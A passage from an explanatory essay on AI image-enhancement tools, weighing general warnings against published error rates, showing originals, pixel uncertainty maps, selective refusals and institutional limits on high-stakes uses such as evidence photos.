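Critics reply that many people use these tools because they lack the means to check the result, so a general warning makes them responsible for a check they can't do. It is even less fair to third parties such as Grove, who neither made the picture nor accepted the tool's terms.

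Leaving the checks to users also takes a lot of time. At one minute per image, they would spend about 67 million hours every week checking those 4 billion images. A developer can test a model once on known scenes and publish the results, so that users don't each have to discover the same weaknesses themselves.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Users are well placed to decide how accurate a picture needs to be, but not to find out how accurate the tool is. Someone deciding whether to use an enhanced face to accuse a person would first need to know how often the tool gets faces wrong in footage of similar quality, which the developer can measure far more easily. Leaving the final judgement to users therefore seems reasonable only if the company gives them error rates and examples of typical failures, rather than just telling them to "check important information".

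Public education and labelling rules can't replace this information. Kovalchuk (2026) similarly argues in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the new rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't deal with the broader threats to democracy on their own.

### Alternatives to a general warning

The most useful addition to an edited picture is usually the original, as in Westbrook and Michigan. Showing it takes almost no effort when the person posting the picture has both versions. This isn't possible for a picture made from a text prompt, which has no original, or for a fast medical scan when the hospital never took a full one.

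The original also tends to get lost when people copy and share the edited version. A provider could include a link or a record of the changes in the file, but Article 50 doesn't require a full history of a picture's origin and edits. The MIT experiment also doesn't show how well a side-by-side comparison would protect memory, because participants saw the two versions several minutes apart.

An uncertainty map would show which parts of an enhanced picture are guesses. Software can make one by running the same enhancement several times and measuring how much each pixel varies. If four runs give a pixel the values 40, 160, 40 and 160, the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is 60. If they give another pixel 99, 101, 99 and 101, the average is also 100 but the standard deviation is 1. The program could colour the first pixel red and leave the second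 unmarked.

None of the label experiments described here tested such a map, and the closest evidence is about text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, cite a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance on chatbots' answers. A warning on a particular answer gives people a better idea of when to be careful than one under every answer. Warnings on particular parts of a picture could help in the same way.

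Uncertainty maps could mislead people too, because an object that the model invents in every run will look certain. Viewers may also assume that the unmarked parts are correct, as people seem to have done with unmarked headlines. A simpler option is to leave the uncertain parts blurred. The picture would be less attractive, but nobody would need to explain the blur, and it would remain in screenshots.

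It is better for AI tools to refuse some requests, such as unmasking a stranger, because they cannot accurately reconstruct the hidden face. The case for refusing to sharpen a blurred face is weaker, because the user might be restoring a photograph of a grandparent. Tools also refuse inconsistently, as the BBC's tests with altered faces showed, and a determined user can usually try another product.

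Companies can also restrict high-stakes uses. OpenAI's 2024 terms prohibited people from using output about a person to make decisions with a legal or material effect on them, including those about jobs, housing and medical care. This rule addresses the right danger, but the company rarely sees how people use a picture after downloading it.

Institutions are better able to enforce such limits, as courts do with evidence and hospitals can with scans. A police department could ban generative edits to evidence photographs and require officers to keep the original file. This rule would also protect people who never see a warning, including suspects whose property is in the photograph.
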